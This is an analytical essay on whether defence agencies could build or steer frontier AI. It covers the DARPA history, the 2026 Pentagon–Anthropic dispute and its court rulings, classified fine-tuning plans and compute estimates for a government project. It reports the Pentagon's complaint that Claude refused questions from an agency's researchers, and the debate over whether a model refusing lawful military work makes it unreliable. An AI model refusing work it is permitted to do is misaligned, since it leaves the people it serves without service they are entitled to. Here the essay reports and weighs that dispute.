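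The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to build machine intelligence was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Japan had announced a huge programme to build "fifth generation" computers, and Washington took it as a challenge, as it had Sputnik. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, reports that the planners imagined a machine that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

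DARPA's planners expected progress to flow upwards through a pyramid of technologies, as War on the Rocks describes it. Better chips and computer designs at the bottom would support skills such as understanding speech and interpreting photographs, with AI at the top. The programme offered each of the armed services something it might want: a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, software for managing battles for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that DARPA also used these three applications to steer the programme and judge its progress. One early target was to understand speech in real time with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

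By 1985 the programme had 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry. By the late 1980s it was clear that the projects would not combine into a thinking machine, and insiders blamed poor integration, organisation and communication. Jack Schwartz, the new head of the office responsible for the programme, cut AI funding deeply after 1987. He thought DARPA should back technologies when they were ready to advance rapidly, and he didn't think AI would be the next to do so.

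The spending did produce useful technology. The Army's robotic vehicle and a sister project at Carnegie Mellon University laid much of the groundwork for driverless cars. DART, a logistics program introduced in 1991, helped plan military transport in the Gulf War. By one account, it had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. But DART was a logistics tool, nothing like the machine intelligence the programme ultimately aimed to build.

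*ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, concludes that the results were mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. The arithmetic supports this. Ten billion operations a second is about a hundred-thousandth of what a single advanced AI chip can now do, and developers use tens of thousands of those chips for months. (Instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same, but the gap is so large that the difference hardly matters.) Better management could have much improved the programme without producing the machine the planners wanted.

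The hardware and data that AI had lacked came mostly from commercial markets. Millions of video-game players paid for better graphics chips, which researchers found were also good at training neural networks. The web supplied the text. DARPA had funded much of the early research behind the internet, but Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the web itself with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI.

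Commercial laboratories also have an advantage in raising capital. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment buys better machines, the machines produce more capable models, and the models attract users and more investment. A defence programme has no such cycle. An excellent military model might save lives or win battles, but it doesn't bring in subscriptions to pay for its successor, so Congress must vote to fund each new generation.

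### Why a general-purpose technology stays civilian

Economists have an explanation for why militaries might keep following commercial laboratories. A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving, and becomes much more valuable as other technologies change around it. Factory owners gained very little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, but much more from giving every machine its own motor and rearranging the building.

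In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that the civilian economy has far more uses for a general-purpose technology than a military does, so it attracts most of the money, skill and related invention. They contrast this with nuclear power, where a country can keep a strong weapons programme without a strong civilian industry. Their main hypothesis is that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it, and that even a highly motivated military will struggle without one.

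Electricity is their test case. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, complained in 1896 that most of the navy's electrical experts had left for civilian jobs. Before the First World War, the Russian army paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners.

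Ding and Dafoe then look at submarines to check whether Russia was behind in every technology. Submarines are a narrower technology, and a navy can build good ones with fewer specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment, as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison is clever, but it covers only one pair of countries, and Russia also had trouble with its submarines when the war cut off supplies of German engines.

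This theory is about which armies get the most out of a technology, and applying it to who trains the largest models requires a further step. Defence money can also help start a general-purpose technology. The US Army Signal Corps, for example, was important to the early development of the transistor. The claim is that the civilian economy usually takes over once a technology has enough non-military uses, which fits the history of AI fairly well.

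The forecast of timing seems less reliable. If AI followed electricity, its largest effects on military power might not arrive until around the 2050s, but armed forces have since put language models on classified networks within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Reorganising an army around AI is much harder than giving an officer a chatbot, so the slow part may still be to come. Even so, delays in adoption are weak evidence about who will control the next training run.

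The comparison with electricity also supports an argument about secrecy made in a July 2024 forum reply to Aschenbrenner. For a bomber such as the B-2, the government protects the last few steps of production, including the blueprints, but not how to make the electricity, steel and computers the bomber needs. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the supply chain. If a frontier model is more like electricity, the Pentagon can buy it openly and keep secret only the data, tools and plans it adds.

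The reply used Aschenbrenner's own evidence for this. He had noted that GPT-4 could solve about 2 per cent of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while an agent system built around a model could solve 14 to 23 per cent. Much of the value seemed to come from what people added to the raw model. One commenter objected that such additions took little work, since his own start-up had built good ones with a few engineers in a few months. He argued that the enormous training cluster was the hard part to copy, so a government worried about China would want to guard the cluster and the weights it produced.

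That objection has got stronger. In 2024 a model needed a lot of help to do anything alarming, but by 2026 Anthropic was holding back Mythos because of what the model itself could do. A model can still be a general-purpose technology, but the more it can do straight out of training, the less it resembles electricity and the more reason a government has to guard it at the source. Someone who copied such a model could use it to break into a power station, a risk that electricity never posed.

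### Commercial origins are not a guarantee

A technology can start in private companies and still end up under state control. Electricity was a commercial product, but during the First World War the US War Industries Board restricted its civilian use in important industrial areas so that war factories could have more, as Ding and Dafoe recount.

Radio is an even better example. The US Navy trailed the private sector for years and took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. But in April 1917, within weeks of the United States entering the First World War, the Navy took over almost all of the country's commercial radio stations. It also protected manufacturers from the patent disputes that had stopped them from combining the best designs, and it probably sped up radio's development. It gave the stations back in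 1920, after Congress had declined to make the arrangement permanent.

AI may be easier to seize than either of these. Generating plants were scattered across the country, whereas much of the computing for a frontier model can be on one campus owned by one company. The staff and paying customers would still be a problem, but industry's lead gives the government something worth taking.

The case that militaries follow commercial laboratories is therefore strongest in ordinary times, when the Pentagon can get better models by buying them than by competing with their makers. The 2025 figures suggest that competing would be extremely expensive. A war or a terrible accident could quickly change that calculation, and we can't estimate the likelihood of either event from the economics of general-purpose technologies.

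### What militaries have built so far

The language-model systems that armed forces have built for themselves mostly fit the pattern of militaries following commercial laboratories. In June 2024 the US Air Force launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the Pentagon's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software around the models and controlled who could log in, but the models came from outside developers, and officials said they weren't committing to any one of them. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a department-wide service, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model.

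Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, went a step further with Defense Llama by changing the model's weights. The company announced Defense Llama in November 2024. It had fine-tuned Llama 3, whose weights Meta had published, on material such as military doctrine and the law of war. It wanted the model to answer operational planning questions that an ordinary chatbot might refuse.

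The base model wasn't at the frontier. The larger of the two Llama 3 models that Meta released in April 2024 had 70 billion parameters (its weights) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so this model took about 6 × 10^24 operations, or about a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order. If Scale used this version, its fine-tuning would have added very little to that total, and Meta would have paid for nearly all of the training.

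Israel may have the most independent effort among US allies. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been training a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The unit had collected about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it in spoken dialects that commercial models handled badly. Reservists from technology companies reportedly supplied some of the expertise, as Ding and Dafoe would expect of an army with a strong civilian industry behind it. The report did not make clear whether the model had been deployed.

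A dataset of 100 billion words is small by frontier standards, perhaps one or two per cent of what Meta used for Llama 3, depending on how a developer splits Arabic into tokens. But no company had those recordings, and Unit 8200 wanted a model that understood how Palestinians talk on the phone. It didn't need one that could write software or pass a chemistry exam, so a model far behind the frontier could still be the best in the world at understanding those calls.

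## The case that defence agencies change frontier AI without building it

Unlike Unit 8200, the Pentagon has mostly bought models from the leading companies and pressed them over how it may use those models. On an intermediate view of defence and AI, this pressure could matter more than any military laboratory, because a customer with legal powers might change how a company trains its models, what the models refuse to do and who may inspect them. The company would still own or rent the chips and pay for the training.

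The claim that defence agencies change frontier AI without building it is smaller than the forecast of a state takeover, and events in 2026 tested it. The Pentagon spent most of that year trying to force Anthropic, a frontier laboratory, to give up two limits on the use of its models.

### From the 2025 contracts to the "AI-first" memo

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The stated purpose was to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot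 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, decided that suppliers should not set limits of this kind (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

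Two of his other demands bear more directly on training. Hegseth ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with truthful answers, and he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to use as a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A company whose model fails the benchmarks has to change the model, most likely through fine-tuning, and not just its contract. Hegseth also wanted the newest models on military networks within 30 days of their public release, which leaves the Pentagon little time to test them.

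Hegseth wrote in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This would be alarming if he meant "alignment" in the AI safety sense of getting a model to do what people intend, but the sentence comes from a passage about deployment speed, and he may have meant only imperfect agreement between offices. His tolerance for risk is clearer elsewhere in the memo, where he told officials to approach trade-offs "as if we were at war" and set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not written into law.

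Hegseth clearly expected companies to keep building the models. He wrote that commercial innovation was fuelling the military AI race, and he planned to take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI. His seven showcase projects include software agents for managing battles and faster ways of turning intelligence into weapons. None of them is a plan to train a frontier model, although his memo also refers to projects in classified annexes.

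### The break with Anthropic

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the US military used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the war.

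Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The Pentagon was calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed this out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The contradiction weakens the claim that the danger was urgent more than the claim that there was a danger, since an army may have good reason to stop relying on a supplier and still need months to do it.

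Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave its reasons most bluntly on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asking who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He argued that a product is a supply chain risk if contractors can't use it for their main work. Anthropic describes much narrower restrictions. It says it asked for two exceptions, and neither, as stated, covers ordinary weapons design or battle management.

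The Pentagon's argument in court, the stronger of the two, was about reliability. Officials worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. They pointed out that Claude had refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers and that Anthropic had called one possible operation a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He thinks a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure what the system will do.

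Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons is also about reliability. The company says current models are not dependable enough for such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. The same model could fail to act when ordered, as the Pentagon fears, and attack the wrong target, as Anthropic fears. Changing the contract can't settle either concern, because the contract only determines who decides when the model is good enough. Anthropic defends the surveillance exception on different grounds, calling mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, while the Pentagon says the law should set the limit.

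At least one other supplier says it has kept similar limits. When OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks at the end of February, Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. If he is right, OpenAI gave up little by agreeing to lawful uses. But limits that follow existing law and policy may end when either changes.

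### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco it challenged the designation made under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's order to the agencies and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on 26 March and again in her final ruling on 27 August. In the final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she described the government's evidence as "slim" (p. 1). She found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

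The second designation was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

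The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. The DC Circuit did not dispute Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, or her view that the defence procurement law requires one. The majority held that FASCSA requires no hostile motive, only that the Pentagon be reasonable in concluding that Claude posed a risk.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority still thought that Anthropic could influence the model, because it had trained it and could in theory send updates. The same is true of almost every company that sells a frontier model, so the majority's view could affect the whole industry. The majority also relied on the refusals and on Anthropic's objection to a specific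 operation. The Pentagon would therefore find it harder to exclude a supplier that had never objected, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to object.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence of a pattern. News outlets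 had reported no decision by early December 2026, so the FASCSA designation remained in force.

### Removing Claude from military systems

The Pentagon took about two months longer than planned to stop using Claude. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that all work on Maven, the military's main AI platform, had moved months earlier. In October a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

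Some people familiar with the systems disputed this, according to a BBC report reprinted as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said the department had still been using Claude a week before that announcement, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran, and several said the model was embedded in Maven. Both accounts might be partly right if Maven offered the new models before everyone had stopped using the old one. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are "not just plug and play". It is also slightly unclear whether the Pentagon has completely stopped using Claude. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using it at all, he said only that it wasn't doing so for war or supply-chain activities.

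The Pentagon had lined up replacements in its May agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, though he had reason to favour the replacements. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government systems' missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents or use the system inside an email inbox. Until the Pentagon's software lets people do as much with a model as they can at home, comparisons like this won't show which model is better for military work.

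The slow removal also means that a supplier can have leverage over the Pentagon. A company whose model is hard to replace can risk refusing some demands, at least for a while. Michael has drawn this lesson too, calling it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company had made it.

### What the legal powers can compel

In its contracts, the Pentagon can make "any lawful use" a condition of purchase and specify how a model should behave, much as it specifies the armour on a truck. But a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to sell, and the Pentagon then has neither the model nor any say over it.

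Under FASCSA, an agency can use a supply-chain designation to exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts, so contractors must remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. The designation does not oblige Anthropic to supply, alter or train anything. Anthropic could retrain Claude in the hope of regaining access to Pentagon contracts, but that would be a commercial decision made under pressure.

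The wider ban on doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous to the company. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and SpaceX, both Pentagon contractors. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's AI computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It signed both deals after Judge Lin's March ruling. If the ban had survived and officials had enforced it as written, those suppliers would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic might have lost the machines it uses for training. Officials could therefore have halted its training, though they could not have chosen what it trained.

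The Defense Production Act is the only power officials have used or threatened that might let them order training directly. Hegseth threatened to use it in February but chose the designation instead. The Act gives the government a much firmer claim to a finished model than to a retrained one, partly because the regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. The government would have to persuade a court that Claude without its refusals is the same product. An order to train a new frontier model would be even harder to justify as an order for an existing product.

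The Commerce Department has another power, export controls, which it reportedly imposed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June and lifted on 30 June. Export controls restrict who may receive a model, so they can reduce the income from it, but they don't set rules for training the next one.

None of these powers is known to have made a company train a model. The best evidence that a government customer can change a model's behaviour is that Anthropic resolved the refusals the Pentagon complained about, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out. Companies routinely fix problems for important customers, and a safety refusal can look like one of those problems. This kind of influence is hard to see from outside because it doesn't need a threat or a lawsuit.

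### Training a copy on secret data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to train copies of commercial models on classified data. Until then, the models could only read such data. An analyst could ask a model to summarise a secret report, but the model's weights stayed the same. Training on thousands of reports would change the weights, which might then contain some of the secrets. The Pentagon would therefore have to guard the trained copy as carefully as the reports.

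The Decoder also reports that the Pentagon wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Company employees would see the classified data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. A developer might therefore know little about what its own model had learned, and independent researchers probably couldn't examine the model at all. This would limit who can inspect a powerful model, even if its abilities hardly changed.

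Fine-tuning a copy of an existing model takes far less computing than training a frontier model from scratch. Suppose a company fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on ten billion tokens of military text. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/1,500 of what Meta used to train the model. The Pentagon would have a model with detailed knowledge of military affairs, but the model's general abilities would come almost entirely from Meta's work.

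Work on the copy also wouldn't contribute to later models unless someone applied its lessons to the main model. The company would keep improving its commercial version, and the military copy would slowly fall behind. The Pentagon would then have to repeat the tuning and testing on each new version, making it harder to meet Hegseth's demand for the latest models within 30 days. It could save effort by persuading the company to build what it wanted into the main model, and those changes would then affect every other customer too.

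The military versions released since March are more modest than the plan. On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok to GenAI.mil, the portal that had opened with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials approved both for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file handling, shared projects and custom assistants for work such as planning, logistics and travel forms. A company could provide all of these features without changing the model's weights, although DefenseScoop, which published the report, has called these models "military-tuned". Because both products are for unclassified work, their release does not show that anyone has begun training on classified data.

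The release also suggests that the Pentagon can be slow to act on its own demands. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on the portal. ChatGPT and Grok arrived more than eight months later, and the dispute kept Claude off it.

### Whether the Pentagon is too small a customer to matter

The obvious objection is that the Pentagon spends too little to steer AI companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At that rate, the company earned $200 million, the ceiling of its Pentagon contract, about every 26 hours. That sum would pay for about two days of the computing power it is renting from SpaceX, at the full price of $3.1 billion a month.

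The comparison was less extreme when the contracts were new, because Anthropic has grown so fast since then. The most the Pentagon could spend under Anthropic's contract was $200 million, about 4 per cent of the company's revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The true share must have been smaller, because the $200 million covered the whole contract rather than one quarter. The four 2025 contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million, and no company would redesign its main product for that money alone.

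The reply is that the Pentagon's leverage is legal and political. A customer that spends very little can still do a company great damage if it can tell other customers to stay away. Anthropic told the court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, more than the Pentagon would have paid it under the 2025 agreement. Harris and Cho also describe growing caution among contractors. Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks in its stock-market prospectus, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, although investors can learn little from such a long list about how likely any single risk is.

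So far this leverage has not worked on Anthropic. It has publicly kept its two limits, and its revenue rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the government's actions. In November the company went public at a value of nearly $2 trillion. Michael repeated the supply-chain charge on television the next day, while the shares were falling, and the Trump ally Steve Bannon complained about his timing. Michael can't have caused much of the fall, because most of the drop from the shares' peak had come the day before.

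The Pentagon's designation has not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government market either. On 27 October the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced a deal offering them a 40 per cent discount on Claude. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations now use the model, and that use by civilian federal agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

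Anthropic may be unusually hard to pressure because it has rich customers and a reputation for safety to protect. A smaller laboratory dependent on defence work might have given in. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence chief Avril Haines, raised this concern when they asked the DC Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

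That is a prediction from people who had taken Anthropic's side, and no supplier has publicly dropped a safeguard because of the designation. But a company that gave in would have little reason to announce it. It could leave a refusal out of the next round of fine-tuning, or never propose a limit, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this from an ordinary product decision. Comparing the government version of a model with the public one in tests would help, if the Pentagon and the company allowed it.

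## What a government would need to train a frontier model itself

A government that no longer wanted to negotiate with suppliers could try to train a frontier model itself. It would need chips, money, electricity, experienced staff and knowledge of the best methods. It could buy or seize much of this quickly, but some of it would take time however much it spent.

### What 100,000 chips could do

The largest AI supercomputer the Energy Department has announced is called Solstice. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), it will have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and stand at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago. Suppose the government gave the whole machine over to one training run. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training.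 Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume they reach 35 per cent of that speed, and run them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10^26 operations

For comparison, Berg and Ho (*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, 2025) put training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in July 2025. So Solstice could have trained Grok 3 in about two months.

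Newer models are harder to compare, because the leading companies don't usually publish their training compute. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Berg and Ho's article, has used a trend of training compute growing fourfold a year. If that trend has held since Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the largest run of December 2026 would be about 5 × 10^27 operations, and Solstice would need two years to match it. This is an extrapolation, but the true figure would have to be much lower for Solstice to count as a frontier machine.

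The official performance figure makes Solstice look much stronger than this. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and a 10,000-chip companion called Equinox combined. (An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second.) That is almost nine times the speed per chip in the calculation above. Much of the difference comes from precision, since a chip works faster when each number has fewer bits. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, a government machine called Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, can reach 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit numbers and only about 0.3 with the 64-bit numbers used in the usual supercomputer rankings. Training at 8 bits might double Solstice's total, but the 4-bit speed mostly matters for running finished models.

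Solstice also doesn't seem to exist yet. An undated Argonne National Laboratory page lists Solstice and Equinox as in planning. In July 2026, nine months after the announcement, Argonne asked companies how they might help it build a 100,000-chip centre. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) doesn't name Solstice, but the site and size match. Argonne expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. If the money arrived in January 2027, that phase would end in mid-2028, and on the fourfold trend the frontier would have moved by another factor of eight.

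The government does have Lux, which opened to scientists in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AMD chips. By the same calculation, at 16 bits, Lux could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. This is slightly more than was used to train GPT-4, which was more than three years old by then.

### A project on the scale of Apollo

A determined government could assemble far more computing power than Solstice has. Berg and Ho imagined a project that pooled the private sector's chips and spent the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak (0.4 per cent, or $122 billion a year) or as NASA did at the height of Apollo (0.8 per cent, or $244 billion). They assumed the politics and funding would work out, and asked what the physical limits would be. They said they weren't predicting or recommending such a project.

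They estimated the result in two ways. The first assumes that the government spends at the Apollo rate for three years, that a fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year. A 100-day training run at the end, using 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, would then perform 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second projects NVIDIA's sales in the United States and assumes that one project gets most of the chips. That project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations. They settled on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, which is 500 times the computing used to train Grok 3 and about two years ahead of the trend.

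The two methods give similar results because the Apollo budget was close to what American buyers were on course to spend on AI hardware anyway. Much of the acceleration therefore comes from pooling computing power that would have been bought regardless. Berg and Ho calculate that an organisation controlling all of the country's AI computing power would have four or five times as much as the largest existing project, and that this would advance frontier AI by about a year even if the government did little else.

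Company spending has risen a lot since then. At the full price, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX alone will cost about $37 billion a year. A government spending $122 billion a year would be competing with several other very large customers, and its orders would push up prices, which Berg and Ho left out of their calculation. But if the government pooled the companies' chips, their higher spending would help it, because there would be more chips to pool.

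A government project would also almost certainly miss the end of 2027, because nobody has started one. If Congress approved the Apollo budget tomorrow and the money was spent from 2027 to 2029, better chips would raise the first estimate from 1.2 × 10^29 to about 2 × 10^29 operations. But if the companies stay on the fourfold trend, their largest runs will reach about 3 × 10^29 by the end of 2029. A government project that only bought new chips would then have spent around $730 billion to come close to the commercial frontier. To pass it, the government would probably have to pool or take over the companies' computing, which is also the quickest route.

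Berg and Ho mention two other reasons their estimate could be wrong. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Also, before attempting a training run hundreds of times larger than their last, developers usually do smaller runs to find out what breaks, and each test has to wait for the results of the one before.

### Money, power, people and methods

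The United States could afford this, but Congress has to approve the spending, and it has already refused a request from the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project rate. Money is so tight that Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the Genesis Mission, has had to deny reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

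The department has used private money to build its machines, which gives it less control over them. AMD paid part of the cost of Lux, and only half of the machine's time goes to Genesis, with the rest for sale. Argonne is also asking who would want to use or reserve capacity at its new centre. A company that puts billions into Solstice will presumably expect something in return, so the government may not be able to use the whole machine for a 100-day run without the investors' agreement. It could claim priority under the Defense Production Act, but investors might then refuse to fund the next machine.

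Electricity looks like an easier problem, at least in theory. Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Power stations above three gigawatts have taken about five years to build. But American companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. It could also enlarge a site already under construction, such as the one at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and take the remaining power from nearby plants. That would use about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's.

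Much of the new gas capacity was already meant for data centres, so a project that claimed it would be taking power from the companies. A state with plenty of generating capacity may also lack the lines to carry that power to one place. A machine the size of Solstice would avoid most of these problems. It would need about 150 megawatts at the same power per chip as xAI's Colossus, or somewhat more because Blackwell chips use more electricity.

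Skilled people are harder to get than electricity, because a government can't seize them. The Energy Department's laboratories have roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). Many are very good at running supercomputers, but few have trained a frontier language model. Experience seems to matter even at the companies that have it. Berg and Ho note that GPT-4.5 took longer and required far more human effort than OpenAI had expected. A government could try to hire people with that experience, but it would be competing with some of the best-paid jobs in the world, and security clearances would slow recruitment, especially of researchers born abroad.

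Those researchers would also bring the methods. A reader's comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* explains Aschenbrenner's view that better algorithms divide the cost of the training cluster. If a company can get the same result with a third of the computing, a government using older methods would get no more from Solstice's 7 × 10^26 operations than the company would from 2.3 × 10^26. Published papers and open-weight models would give the government a decent start. It could also try to make a company hand over its code, but the code wouldn't include everything the staff had learned from failed experiments.

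### What Washington is doing now

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a national AI project, and it aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. It had funded 297 projects by October 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). More than 340 companies, universities and laboratories have joined its consortium (Burt, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, 2026). Microsoft has promised $60 million, including $40 million in credit for its cloud computing and AI services over three years.

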